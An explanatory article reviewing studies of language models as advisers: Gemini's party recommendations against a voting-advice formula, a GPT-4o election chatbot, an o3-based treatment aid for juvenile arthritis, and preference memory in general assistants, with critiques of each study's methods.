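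The researchers compared its advice with that of a formula similar to a voting advice application's. For each issue, the formula multiplies the distance between the voter's position and the party's by the importance rating. It recommends the party with the smallest total across all issues. The party positions came from a 2024 survey of experts.

Gemini's recommendation matched the formula's for 68% of people. For the other 32%, it recommended a party further from their views by this measure. Gemini recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of people, compared with 19% for the formula, and the left-wing Die Linke to 2%, compared with 5%.

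Gemini received everyone's preferences as numbers, so a faulty conversation can't explain these errors. As in the Dutch test, it usually chose the correct side of politics but often the wrong party within it. Most of the extra AfD recommendations went to people whom the formula matched with the conservative CDU/CSU or the liberal FDP. Gemini recommended the centre-left SPD to most of the people whom the formula matched with Die Linke. Audits of other kinds of advice similarly found that models could identify which way a person leaned but not how far.

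Atkinson and Saproza suggest several explanations, including that Gemini may have chosen parties by something other than their distance from the voter. Suppose a voter is at 8 on immigration, where 6 is the midpoint and 11 is the most restrictive, and the parties are at 7 and 11. The formula picks the party at 7 because it is only one point away, while a model that picks the party pushing hardest in the voter's direction would choose the one at 11.

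That would explain the extra recommendations for the AfD, but on the left it should have favoured Die Linke over the more moderate SPD, and the opposite happened. The amount of text about each party in the training data might explain why Gemini favoured the SPD over Die Linke, but it is less clear why this would favour the AfD over the larger CDU/CSU. Gemini may also have placed the parties differently from the experts. If its answers reflected positions that parties adopted during the 2025 campaign, the comparison would count those answers as errors.

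The study's results were more encouraging when it compared Gemini's advice with how people voted. For just over half of them, Gemini recommended a party closer to their stated views than the one they voted for, and for about 12% it recommended one further away. The average gain was equivalent to a party moving about 1.5 points closer to the voter on an issue of the highest importance.

This test is easier than it sounds because the score covers only the three issues Gemini had information about, while people also vote on other issues, on candidates and out of loyalty. The formula could never do worse than someone's actual vote, because by definition it picks the party with the best score. The paper also describes the files inconsistently, saying that Gemini received only preferences and priorities but listing each person's actual vote among the columns in the data. If Gemini saw the votes,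 they may have influenced its advice.

The expected gain was 43% larger for people with the least interest in politics than for those with the most, and 32% larger for the least educated than for the most educated. Voting advice applications mostly attract educated people who already follow politics, so a chatbot could be more useful to the people they don't reach. But those people may be the least likely to notice a bad recommendation.

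### A chatbot that asks the statements itself

Zhu and colleagues built a chatbot that combined open conversation with a questionnaire. Before the 2024 European Parliament election, 331 people in Germany tried it. They first asked whatever they liked about the election, then chose which parties and topics to include. The chatbot presented ten policy statements in turn and asked for a position on each, using a three-point scale. People could also explain their answers or ask what a statement meant. After each response, the chatbot explained how the person's position compared with those of the chosen parties, and at the end it ranked the parties.

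People found the chatbot easy to use and informative, and most said they would use a similar one again. Those with less education were more likely to feel informed. The conversations prompted people to reflect on their views without necessarily changing them. But many hesitated to trust the chatbot because it didn't disclose its sources.

They had some reason to hesitate, because the chatbot ran on GPT-4o with special instructions but no collection of party documents, so it relied on the model's own knowledge of party positions. The questionnaires covered political attitudes, ease of use, voting intentions and the quality of the answers, but didn't test what people had learned. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether people would have reflected just as much after using Wahl-O-Mat. The participants were also unusual in that they leaned left and 88% had used Wahl-O-Mat before,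 compared with an estimated 37% of eligible voters.

Only 39% of participants answered all ten statements. A fixed series of questions may feel tedious in a chat, where each answer has to be typed and is followed by an explanation. But people may also have stopped because they had already learned what they wanted to know from the open conversation. The typical session lasted about ten minutes and included 15 messages from the user, so even those who stopped early had usually put in some effort. Developers who rely on a complete set of answers should still expect many people to leave before the end.

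Conversation may be more useful for explaining the statements than for replacing them. Naomi Kamoen of Tilburg University helped develop a chatbot that explains terms in Dutch election statements, using answers written by researchers. Zhu and colleagues cite studies in which chatbots of this kind improved people's political knowledge, especially among those who knew less about politics. The voter can ask what a statement means before choosing a position, and the application still uses its own database and matching rule. This avoids the random clicks and the chatbot's guesses about where parties stand.

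### A decision aid for juvenile arthritis

*An LLM-based decision aid for collaborative decision-making in juvenile idiopathic arthritis* (Barbaric, Benseler and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a system that collects preferences through a questionnaire but leaves the recommendation to a language model. Juvenile idiopathic arthritis causes lasting joint inflammation in children. Doctors often have to try several drugs, and the guidelines offer only limited evidence for choosing between them.

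The patient answers questions about treatment preferences that the researchers chose by reviewing what matters to patients and families. The system combines the answers with the patient's medical data and looks up relevant passages in a collection of guidelines, drug information and studies. OpenAI's o3 model then suggests up to two treatment plans. No formula connects the preferences to the plans, so how much each preference counts depends on the model.

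Three specialists rated the system's output for ten cases, which gave 30 ratings on each measure. The cases used real medical data, but GPT-5 generated the patients' preferences, which the study coordinator then reviewed.

| Measure | Ratings of acceptable or excellent |
|---|---|
| Safety | 97% |
| Acknowledging the patient's preferences | 97% |
| Appropriateness of the treatment | 70% |
| Factual consistency | 60% |

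The high score for acknowledging patients' preferences is weak evidence that the system respected them, since a model can acknowledge a preference without acting on it. The researchers could have run each case twice with opposite preferences to see whether the recommended drugs changed. They could also have asked real patients whether the plan reflected their stated preferences.

The system chose the same combination of drug types as each specialist in only one case out of ten, and matched the patient's actual treatment in two. But no two specialists agreed in more than one case either, so we can't tell from these figures how often the system was wrong.

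The specialists' comments are more informative. Five cases had low average scores for facts or appropriateness. In three of them, the system recommended methotrexate, a standard arthritis drug, to patients who had already taken it. The specialists objected that methotrexate had previously worked only in combination with another drug, and that these patients needed stronger treatment. In the other two, the system recommended stepping up treatment when the specialists would have waited to see whether the current drugs worked. A better preference questionnaire wouldn't have prevented these mistakes, because they concern the patients' medical history.

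The researchers also showed the system to 34 patients, most of them aged 12 to 18. About half (48%) said it would help them talk with their doctor, and another 30% said it might. They were less sure it would help them choose a medicine, and 52% answered "maybe". Some valued the questions more than the recommendation. One patient said the questionnaire made them realise they hadn't been thinking about what mattered to them, and others expected it to remind them of symptoms to mention. Many saw the system as a way to prepare for an appointment where the doctor would still make the final recommendation.

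The patients were describing what they expected after a brief demonstration, and hadn't used the system to make a treatment decision. Like conventional decision aids, the system needs a randomised trial. One group could answer the questionnaire and take a summary to the doctor, and another could also receive the model's treatment plans. Comparing the groups would show whether the plans add anything to the questionnaire, or whether their factual errors outweigh the benefit.

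### Preferences in general-purpose assistants

General-purpose assistants mostly collect preferences more loosely. ChatGPT, for example, has let users write standing instructions that apply to later conversations, and assistants can ask follow-up questions when a request is vague. A renter could write "I value my time" once and have the assistant consider it when recommending a flat, a flight or a plumber. But the assistant would have to guess each time how much an hour is worth to the renter.

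A form could ask for the amount directly, but a saved number can also be misapplied. The renter's $18 is a monthly price for saving one minute on a regular commute, so it shouldn't be applied to a minute saved on a single flight. An assistant that stores preferences would need to record what each number refers to and let the renter update the numbers when their circumstances change.

Companies can easily count how many people answer a follow-up question or say they like it, but neither number shows that the advice improved. A company with a shopping assistant could give the questions to a randomly chosen group of users and not to the rest, then compare how many in each group return or replace what they bought. Returns are an imperfect measure, since people also keep products they regret buying, but they wouldn't depend on whether people felt understood.
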